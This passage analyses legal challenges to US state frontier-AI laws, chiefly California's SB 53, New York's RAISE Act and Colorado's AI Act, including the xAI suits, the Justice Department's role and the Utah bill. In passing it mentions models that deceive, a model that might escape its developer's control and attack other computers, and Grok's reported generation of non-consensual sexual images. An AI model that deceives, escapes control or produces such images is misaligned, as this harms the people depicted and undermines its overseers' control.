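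A developer may not be able to leave the California market either. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block users by location, but if it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and use the model in California. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that recent state proposals impose costs on other states that substantially outweigh the local benefits, and leave developers few ways to reduce those costs. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is, so the 2023 pork ruling shouldn't settle the matter.

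SB 53's wording gives this argument some support, because the act has no provision confining it to models built or offered in California. In the pork case, the state regulated sales within its borders. Mezzina thinks a hypothetical law against raising pigs inhumanely anywhere, if the pork later reached California, would still raise serious constitutional questions. Read literally, SB 53 goes further than his example, because it applies even to a model that never reaches California.

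A court probably wouldn't read SB 53 so literally. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers, points out that courts can interpret a law with no stated geographic limit as applying only within the state, to avoid a constitutional problem. A developer that trained a model in Texas and kept it away from Californians might then be exempt from SB 53, but the act would remain valid for everyone else. The RAISE Act has less need for this interpretation because it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that this limit may help the act survive a legal challenge.

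The third lawyer, William Jay, objected to laws that bar a company from marketing a model until it has filed paperwork with a state. He accepted that the burden might be small, but called such a requirement "the camel's nose into the tent", because a company would need one state's permission to do business in a national market. New York's disclosure statement is a requirement of this kind, but it applies only in New York and is easy to satisfy. SB 53 does not require companies to get approval.

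The states also have a good answer to the claim that developers cannot make a separate model for California, which is that SB 53 does not require one. California's pork law forced farmers to change how they housed their animals, whereas SB 53 has developers follow rules that they largely chose. A developer can post the same framework for every state and report every incident by the shortest deadline. The cost of doing so is small for a company with over $500 million in annual revenue.

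The challengers could reply that the local benefits are small too, since an AI catastrophe might happen anywhere, and the leaked draft of the December 2025 order called the danger "purely speculative". That argument has been harder to make since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A court would also be reluctant to find that paperwork costs outweigh preventing mass deaths among a state's residents.

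The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act was more vulnerable to a Commerce Clause objection, because its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models could have kept a developer from releasing its only version of a model. Andreessen Horowitz was criticising that text when it used the act as an example. The objection became much weaker when New York dropped the ban.

California's climate disclosure laws offer a close comparison. They require large companies that do business in the state, wherever they are based, to publish reports on their emissions and climate risks. Business groups challenged them under the Commerce Clause, the Supremacy Clause and the First Amendment. The district court dismissed the first two claims and let the First Amendment claim continue, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*.

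Most lawyers who have examined the Commerce Clause argument doubt it would succeed. Gibson Dunn shared Bullock's doubts, especially after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Ropes & Gray notes that courts have upheld state rules for internet services despite their effects in other states. Even some critics of state regulation accept that courts have become less receptive to the argument. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out-of-State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes a "significant retreat" by judges and concludes that Congress and the executive branch must act instead.

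### How courts review compelled disclosures

The First Amendment's limit on compelled speech protects companies as well as people. Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of duties to publish and report, this is a more natural line of attack. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default for a law that dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails.
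- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. The test comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising by an electricity company.
- *Zauderer review* is the most lenient. It allows the state to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", as long as they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome. In the original case, from 1985, Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" services to warn clients that they might still owe court costs.

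Courts applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses until *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post certain notices. The Court held that abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has accepted this argument even for scientific disputes, such as whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer.

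*X Corp. v. Bonta* is one of two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 that matter most for AI. The social media company challenged a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit decided that the reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. But it suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

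In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade group for technology companies challenged California's rules on the design of online services that children might use. Companies had to write reports on the risks to children and how they would reduce those risks. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk that children are exposed to harmful content". The reports were confidential and went only to the state, on request, but the court held the First Amendment still applied.

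A state that asks how a developer keeps its model from helping to make nerve gas isn't asking the developer to judge anyone's opinions. In that respect, a framework on catastrophic risk differs from one on harmful content, although the two sound uncomfortably similar.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on the two climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The ruling is now the closest precedent for SB 53, because the panel had to separate factual reports from assessments of future risk.

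One law, SB 253, requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The panel held that California could probably require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations that bore on investors' decisions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. It gave weight to studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

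The panel came to the opposite conclusion about disclosures of emissions from a company's suppliers and customers. Those disclosures concerned the conduct of others and were too far removed from the company's own business to be commercial speech. They probably failed strict scrutiny.

The other law, SB 261, requires companies to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. It also probably failed strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events and make value judgements on a politically contested subject, within a structure set by the state. The panel thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

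These were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win, and WilmerHale expects the parties to seek further review. But a preliminary ruling can block a disclosure law for a long time. The Ninth Circuit had already suspended SB 261 in November 2025, before the first reports were due, and California has never been able to enforce it.

### Sorting the duties in SB 53

The duty to publish a framework is the one most at risk of being struck down. Like SB 261, SB 53 requires companies to discuss future dangers under headings the state chose. A developer must use California's definition of catastrophic risk even if it thinks such risks are fanciful. The subject is also politically contested, including by the White House. *X Corp.* suggests that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies, but SB 53 also requires developers to have a policy.

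California has three good replies. First, a framework covers the developer's own product and procedures, whereas SB 261 concerns how outside events such as storms and new legislation might affect a company. Second, the developer sets its own thresholds and responses, so it doesn't have to endorse the state's view of what is safe. The law firm Akerman similarly compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities laws that require disclosure without letting the government decide which products are good. Third, the framework requirement partly regulates conduct. A developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, according to the California Legislature's official digest, and a duty to implement safety procedures isn't a duty to speak.

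The connection to a commercial transaction may be the weakest part of the state's case. A bank choosing a chatbot for its customers probably doesn't care whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It might care whether the model could escape its developer's control and attack other computers, and investors in the developer certainly would. A court that accepted this connection would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and California would then have a reasonable chance of winning.

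If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths but would struggle to show that the law was narrowly tailored. Supporters argue that SB 53 is a light burden because developers published safety frameworks before it, but a challenger could cite the same fact as evidence that voluntary disclosure works. The state would reply that a company can abandon a voluntary framework at any time. California would also want evidence comparable to the emissions studies that mandatory frameworks reduce risk, but its law has been in force for less than a year.

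The panel suggested that California regulate emissions directly. A state that followed similar advice on AI would stop asking for documents and start restricting which models developers could release. That would ease the First Amendment problem but strengthen the Commerce Clause objection, as with New York's June 2025 bill.

The facts in the transparency report, such as a model's supported languages and intended uses, resemble an ordinary product label and would probably survive any level of review short of strict scrutiny. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are harder to classify. Saying that a model failed a test run by an outside laboratory discloses a fact about the company's own operations, as reporting its emissions would, but saying that the remaining risk is acceptable expresses a judgement. California could therefore defend the summaries more easily if it treated them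 as a record of tests the developer had carried out.

*The incident-report requirement* is much easier to defend. The report describes an event that has already happened, and governments have long required similar reports about workplace injuries, aircraft accidents and the side effects of medicines. It is also confidential, so the developer doesn't have to make a public statement. Confidentiality alone wouldn't save the requirement under *NetChoice*, but the reports in that case contained opinions about future harm. The one category that raises a similar problem is deception by a model where the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the developer has to judge whether the risk has risen.

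The summaries of risk from internal use are also confidential, but they are more vulnerable to a legal challenge than incident reports because they contain risk assessments, much like the reports in *NetChoice*. SB 53's whistleblower rules are the part of the law least likely to be struck down, since they mainly protect employees' speech and don't require companies to express any view on AI risk.

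A challenger could defeat SB 53's framework requirement without invalidating the whole act, because the severability clause would probably let the incident and whistleblower rules stand alone. But California would then lose the public commitments that let outsiders such as the Midas Project compare what a developer promised with what it did.

The same duties may be more likely to survive a challenge in New York under the RAISE Act. Federal appeals there go to the Second Circuit, which doesn't have to follow Ninth Circuit rulings. It has applied *Zauderer* to disclosures unrelated to preventing deception, such as calorie counts on restaurant menus and labels on light bulbs containing mercury. However, a catastrophic-risk framework is very different from those disclosures.

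### The lawsuit over training data

Apart from the suits over Colorado's act, the closest AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued over the law in December 2025. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the complaint as a preview of arguments companies could use against other AI transparency laws.

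On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, saying that they help people decide whether to use xAI's model "relative to the other options" (quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard and said xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

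Supporters of transparency laws worry more about the appeal court's reasoning than about AB 2013 itself. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for SpaceXAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Almost 30 organisations and individuals signed a brief opposing the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a separate brief arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The institute took this position even though it normally argues for stronger free-speech protection.

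In July, before the climate ruling, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the joint brief, said SpaceXAI's chances were "probably pretty low". The ruling arguably helps California defend AB 2013, its training-data law, because the source and size of a dataset are facts about a developer's own operations. It helps less with SB 53. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect those facts to the product, and avoid imposing the government's view of a contested issue. AB 2013 follows that advice more closely than SB 53's framework requirement does.

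SpaceXAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. The trade-secrets argument would be weaker against SB 53, because that law lets developers redact published documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### Existing federal law and foreign affairs

Implied preemption depends on an underlying federal law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls action or authorisation by Congress "the critical predicate". No federal statute requires developers to publish safety frameworks or report AI incidents, and none forbids states from requiring them to. Gibson Dunn examined the existing federal regimes and thought none of them was likely to preempt the most significant laws in Colorado or California. Ropes & Gray add that Congress has twice declined to preempt state AI laws, which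 makes it harder to argue that Congress implicitly intended to preempt them.

National security law might conflict with SB 53 in a particular case, for example if publishing the results of testing a model for biological weapons risks would reveal classified information or break export rules. Federal law would prevail, but SB 53 already allows the developer to remove that information, so a court would have no reason to strike down the duty to publish the rest.

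A bolder argument is that regulating frontier AI is the national government's job because the technology affects military power and competition with China. The Supreme Court has occasionally struck down state laws for interfering in foreign affairs. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), it rejected an Oregon inheritance law that led state judges to evaluate communist governments. The most useful precedent for a challenger is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), because it involved a disclosure law. California had required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Court held, five to four, that this interfered with the President's policy of settling Holocaust-era claims through negotiation.

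A challenger's argument that SB 53 similarly interferes with President Trump's policy of AI dominance would have serious weaknesses. The policy in *Garamendi* rested on agreements the President had made with foreign governments, whereas the December 2025 order is an instruction to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override state law, even though the President was trying to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice. SB 53 also deals with the safety practices of companies, which states have traditionally regulated, and does not address how the United States should treat any other country. If every state law that affected competition with China were invalid, states could hardly regulate factories or power stations.

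In July, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, proposed an "obstruction doctrine" against state intrusion into national affairs. It would combine principles from the Commerce Clause and related provisions that Cato says courts have applied without naming. Cato acknowledges the "struggle to precisely locate" where the Constitution forbids such intrusion. A future Supreme Court might adopt something like this doctrine, but a trial judge ruling on SB 53 today would have little legal authority for applying it.

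### Who could sue

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Litigation Task Force could bring these claims itself. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argues that the Justice Department has neither standing (a sufficient injury of its own) nor a legal right to sue over existing state AI laws. Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expects the department to support companies' lawsuits instead. Ropes & Gray notes that courts have usually let the federal government challenge state laws that conflict with federal ones, but says they might look more closely here because there is no national AI standard for a state to violate.

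The federal government would have difficulty bringing the First Amendment claim because the speech rights belong to the companies, so the best case against SB 53 probably needs a developer willing to bring it. A company could sue before California took action against it if it faced a credible threat of enforcement. But it would have to explain to customers and employees why it objected to publishing its safety rules. Such concerns have deterred SpaceXAI less than other developers.

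### The theories in order of strength

1. *Compelled speech* is the only serious threat at present. Challengers have won in the Ninth Circuit three times since 2024 against duties to report on risks or contested subjects. The published framework is the likeliest target, followed by the summaries of risk assessments, and SB 53 is in more danger than the RAISE Act because of the court that would hear the appeal.
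2. *Regulation of conduct in other states* comes next, mainly because SB 53 has no stated geographic limit. A court that took this objection seriously could fix the problem by reading the act more narrowly, so it is unlikely to be fatal.
3. *Undue burden under Pike* is weaker. The justices left the test unsettled, but publishing documents is a small burden to set against the prevention of mass casualties.
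4. *Foreign affairs* has one helpful precedent in *Garamendi*. It would become more important if the United States made an international agreement on frontier AI that conflicted with the state laws.
5. *Implied preemption by existing federal law* has no suitable statute behind it. It would move to the top of the list if Congress passed one.
6. *Discrimination against other states' companies* has almost nothing to support it in either law.

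Congress could fix a Commerce Clause defect in SB 53 by statute, because it can expressly permit states to burden interstate commerce, but it can't waive the First Amendment. If the courts decided that a state may not make developers publish their views on catastrophic risk, a federal law that replaced SB 53 with a similar duty would face the same objection.

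## What the administration did with the order in 2026

By early December 2026, a year after President Trump signed the order, the Justice Department had not sued any state over a frontier-model law, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had faced no federal challenge. The department's main court action was against Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order named. Federal agencies did only part of the work the order had assigned them, and that part also concerned Colorado. The White House did, however, oppose a frontier-model bill in Utah, and the bill died.

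### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI was the first company to challenge Colorado's act. On 9 April 2026, it asked a federal court to stop the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its model Grok was a high-risk system because customers could use it to screen job applicants or process mortgage documents. Each violation could cost the company $20,000.

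Much of the complaint concerns an exemption in the act. Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment, but exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this required developers to build the state's view of acceptable discrimination into their models, but the exemption permitted such uses without requiring them. Its argument about the duty of reasonable care was stronger, since a cautious developer might adjust its model whenever results differed between groups.

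The complaint makes six constitutional claims. Some of them would also be useful to a company challenging SB 53.

| xAI's claim | Argument against Colorado's act | Use against SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech: the duty to prevent discrimination | The state forces Grok to express its views | Little, since SB 53 doesn't tell developers what a model should say |
| Free speech: the disclosures | Developers must give opinions on a contested subject | Considerable |
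| Regulation of other states | The act covers decisions about Coloradans anywhere in the country | Some, since SB 53 has no stated geographic limit |
| Undue burden on interstate trade | The costs far outweigh any local benefit | Weak, since publishing documents costs large developers little |
| Vagueness | Terms such as "historical discrimination" are unclear | Weak, since SB 53 mostly uses numerical thresholds |
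| Equal protection | The act permits discrimination that the state favours | None |

The disclosure claim comes closest to an attack on frontier-model laws. xAI argued that a required statement that includes a "predictive judgment" isn't "purely factual", and so doesn't qualify for the most lenient review. A safety framework contains many such judgments. The company also argued that AI laboratories already publish reports on bias, and that Colorado could test the models itself. The testing argument would be weaker in California, because a state can test a released chatbot for bias, but it can't test a model that the developer is still using only internally, or see from outside how the developer protects the weights.

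### The Justice Department's part

On 24 April the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit the states' power over AI.

The Department of Justice joined only the equal-protection argument. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the government alleged that Colorado both compelled AI developers to discriminate and allowed them to do so for the sake of diversity. The government argued in its complaint that companies that feared liability would adjust their systems until the results for each group matched, and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In *Justice Department Intervenes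 in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (Department of Justice, 2026), Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

Equal protection is the only claim in the case that has no bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law treats people differently by race or sex. The department did not mention in its announcement the two other theories suggested in the order, interference with interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, either of which could have supported a challenge to a frontier-model law.

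The department also had a procedural reason to choose equal protection. According to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as being of general public importance. Domenico relied on that right. The department therefore avoided the question Butler had raised in December, whether it had any legal right of its own to sue over a state AI law. It could not use that right against SB 53, and there was also no private suit over SB 53 for it to join.

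### Colorado replaces the act

On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted both sides' request to suspend the case and temporarily bar Weiser from enforcing the act. State senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the old act.

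The new act applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions on housing, jobs, loans and similar matters, and it relies mainly on notices. For example, a firm that sells a tenant-scoring program must still give the property company documents on the program's intended uses, training data and limitations. The property company must tell applicants that it uses the program, and within 30 days of rejecting someone it must explain in plain language what part the program played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision.

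The legislature's summary of the new act includes no duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, no risk-management programme and no impact assessments. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. The act also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says could be costly for businesses.

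The federal intervention probably had some influence on this retreat. According to xAI's complaint, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act that session as of 9 April. Legislators introduced one a week after the Justice Department joined the case and passed it within two weeks. Holland & Knight says the rewrite followed months of legal and political pressure.

But Polis, Weiser and the act's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had announced in June 2024, long before the order, that they wanted to revise the act. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser, with several of the state's Democrats in Congress, asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic" that August. The legislators also had their own deadlines, since their session ended in mid-May and the act was to take effect in June. After the signing, Rodriguez told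 CBS News (2026) that the original act "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time. The lawsuit more likely affected the timing, and perhaps the extent, of a change that Colorado was going to make anyway.

The case remains open without a ruling. Between the order suspending it and mid-November, the only new docket entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI has to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the new act, and may first rewrite its complaint. Some of those rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the new duties begin.

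Chung's order also covers the replacement act. Weiser may not pursue violations that occur before the court rules on the injunction or within 14 days after. If the ruling came in April 2027, the state could not penalize a landlord who had failed to notify applicants in February. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that the litigation might delay the new act.

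The federal government may have little left to challenge, because its claim concerned discrimination provisions that the legislature has largely removed. xAI's disclosure claim is more likely to survive, since the new act still requires companies to explain their systems to customers and consumers. If xAI continues the case, the part that goes forward could be the one most relevant to SB 53.

### The record of the AI Litigation Task Force

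The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, as the order required. There is little public record of its work. The announcement of the Colorado intervention quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the Task Force.

The only other known federal filing against a state AI law came in August and opposed Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The state enacted the ban in May with almost unanimous support in both chambers, and xAI sued on 29 July, three days before it took effect. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department supported xAI in a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. The statement cited the December order.

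The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one. For example, the state's ban would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, but federal law would not. On its own, this is a weak argument for preemption, because it doesn't show that Congress meant the federal definition as a ceiling. It would be weaker still against SB 53, which has no federal counterpart.

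The filing also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". That objection could apply to any AI law, including SB 53. It also fits poorly with Sacks's promise at the signing that the administration would protect children's safety. In its answer to xAI, Minnesota cited Grok's record of making sexual images of people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days in the winter of 2025–26.

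In both states the department supported a company that had already sued, as Butler had predicted. It has clear authority to do so, since a federal statute, Ropes & Gray notes, lets it appear in any state or federal court to attend to the interests of the United States. When the department recently sued states itself, over immigration in Texas and Iowa and guns in Missouri, it relied on federal laws that have no counterpart in AI.

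In an internal memo of 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche folded the unit into a Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. In September Trump had told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. The new task force, which the department announced on 5 November, deals mainly with crime, such as AI-enabled fraud and attacks by foreign states. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance, prepared with the task force, on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI.

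State laws remain under threat after the merger, because the new task force takes over the job of challenging them. That job was the old unit's "sole responsibility" under the order, but it is now one of several. A company can't use the December guidance to escape a state duty, because the guidance covers how prosecutors should assess a company and does not regulate AI.

### Utah's frontier-model bill

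The clearest federal action against a frontier-model law took place outside the courts. On 19 January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, introduced House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill applied only to developers of models above a very high computing threshold and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

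The bill would have required developers to publish a public-safety plan, a child-protection plan, and summaries of their risk assessments and of the steps they took against those risks, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers and required reports of serious safety incidents. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill by pointing out that it created no new agency and gave individuals no right to sue.

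Most of this resembles SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The largest difference is the child-protection plan, which neither law requires. In Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the sponsor reported 90% support among Utah voters. Polls that a bill's backers publish deserve some caution, but the House committee that examined the bill approved it unanimously.

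The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then intervened with a one-sentence memo dated 12 February. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) said the administration was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill" that went against its AI agenda. The memo gave no reasons and cited no law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, although the bill was still in the House.

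Officials also spoke to Fiefia several times and urged him to drop the bill. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, they told him that no change would make it acceptable. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected to the interference. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported his view that states should lead on AI policy.

The bill died in the House, though some accounts give the impression that it reached the Senate. Casey Snider, the Republican House majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside without a vote, and the House never returned to it. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that legislators would keep studying the proposal and that he understood the administration's concerns, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

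### Why the Utah bill failed

The timing suggests that the White House killed the bill, and PYMNTS wrote that the letter had "its intended effect". But the bill may also have run out of time, as many state bills do. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* says it failed in the last days of the session. Approval by one committee also doesn't show that a majority of either chamber would have voted for it, and Schultz's promise of further study may have reflected real doubts about the bill's content.

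Lack of time does not easily explain why HB 286, the AI bill the White House had singled out, stalled. Utah News Dispatch reported that bills on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes kept advancing in the meantime. The legislature therefore had time for AI bills and was willing to regulate AI.

The bill may also have failed because the order could have put part of Utah's $317 million broadband grant at risk, though no Utah leader appears to have given this as a reason. Lobbying by AI companies may have contributed too, but the public accounts contain no direct evidence of it. White House opposition is the best-supported explanation because the Speaker mentioned the administration's concerns, but that doesn't prove the bill would otherwise have become law.

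In opposing HB 286, White House officials were apparently objecting to any state law of its kind, even though the President had dropped the criticism of SB 53 from the signed order two months earlier. The bill had nothing to do with discrimination in hiring or lending, and a Republican had written it for a Republican legislature, so the complaint about "woke" AI did not apply. One of its two plans concerned child safety, which the order had told Trump's advisers to leave to the states when they drafted a federal statute. Officials also turned down amendments in advance, so complaints about the bill's details don't explain their opposition either.

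The memo doesn't state the reason for that objection. The White House may have considered catastrophic risk speculative, as its November draft put it. It may equally have wanted to keep a third state from adding to the patchwork, whatever it thought of the risk. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, blamed Sacks personally for a "maximalist approach" to state AI laws.

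There are hints of similar pressure in other states. In March, Republican state legislators signed a joint letter protesting officials' attempts to make "lawmakers in Utah and other states" abandon bills on the risks of leading AI laboratories (quoted in Mintz, 2026). The quoted passage doesn't name the other states, and no similar memo to another legislature seems to have become public. PPC Land called the Utah memo the first known case of the White House intervening directly with a Republican-led legislature to stop AI regulation.

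This kind of pressure is limited because Democratic leaders in New York and Illinois lacked the reasons Utah's Republican leaders had to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. New York completed the RAISE Act six weeks after the memo, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Informal opposition can therefore keep frontier-model laws from spreading to Republican states without weakening those that Democratic states already have.

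### The missing Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish its evaluation of state AI laws. The law firm Jenner & Block (2026) reported in a May client newsletter that the evaluation had not yet appeared, and the department does not seem to have published it since. Without it, there is no public list of "onerous" laws that could include SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

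No official has explained the delay. One plausible reason is that the list would have forced the administration to take a position on SB 53. Including SB 53 would have revived the dispute the White House had avoided by leaving it out of the order, while omitting it would have helped California in any later lawsuit. After May, Commerce also lacked its best example, because Colorado had repealed the provisions that the order criticised.

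The order's condition on leftover BEAD broadband money applies only to states with listed laws, so Commerce can't enforce it as written without a list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year's preemption efforts published on 29 November, mentions the condition but no state that has lost money under it. The outlet specialises in broadband policy, so the omission is reasonable evidence that Commerce had not cut off any state over an AI law. States may still have held back AI bills for fear of losing the money, which would leave little public trace.

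If Commerce did enforce the condition, its authority to do so would be in serious doubt. Congress did not make BEAD grants depend on a state's AI policy, and in July 2025 the Senate removed a provision that would have linked the two. A state could argue that Commerce was imposing a condition Congress had considered and declined to enact. It could also cite the Rhode Island ruling against immigration conditions on transport grants.

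Commerce would probably reply that it has more discretion over how states use the leftover money. The order provides for this argument by directing the department to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten BEAD's mission. The connection is easier to see for a state law that blocks the building of data centres or networks than for SB 53, because a developer's duty to publish a safety framework has no evident effect on rural Californians' access to fast internet.

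### The FCC's proceeding

The FCC chairman's 90 days to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models begin only when Commerce publishes its list, so the FCC has not missed its deadline.

The FCC could have opened a proceeding without waiting, but there is no sign that it adopted a standard in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's review lists the order, a White House proposal to Congress and the FTC's draft statement as the year's main federal attempts, and does not mention the FCC. An FCC standard was the instrument that best fitted SB 53, but this approach has so far had no effect on the law.

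The FCC's limited powers would have constrained a proceeding anyway. Ropes & Gray identifies Section 253 of the Communications Act as the agency's express power to preempt. It applies where a state law prohibits a company from providing a telecommunications service, or effectively does so, and lets the FCC preempt only "to the extent necessary". The order doesn't explain how that power could extend to AI models.

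The FCC might argue that telephone companies now use AI to run their networks, so a state AI law could interfere with their service. This argument would be weak against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A telephone company that buys a model from OpenAI has no duties under either law. Even a telephone company that trained its own frontier model could publish a framework and report incidents without interrupting service.

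### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC also missed the order's deadline. Nearly four months later, on 1 July 2026, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast.

The theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Suppose a lender's model accurately predicts which borrowers will repay, and a state law requires the developer to change the predictions to even out results between groups. If the developer still presents the model as accurate, it might deceive its customers. On this view, the developer cannot obey both the state law and the federal ban, so the federal ban prevails.

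This argument has several gaps. The developer could avoid deceiving customers, and so comply with both laws, by telling them that it had adjusted the predictions. Ropes & Gray add that lawyers have not traditionally read Section 5 as displacing state law. States enforce their own consumer-protection statutes alongside it, often in cooperation with the FTC. States could also invoke the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. It is also uncertain what counts as altering a "truthful output" when a model predicts something that hasn't happened yet.

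Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed an objection on 31 July, arguing that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC is right about a policy statement, because a judge could at most find the FTC's reasoning persuasive, but the claim is too broad if applied to everything the FTC issues.

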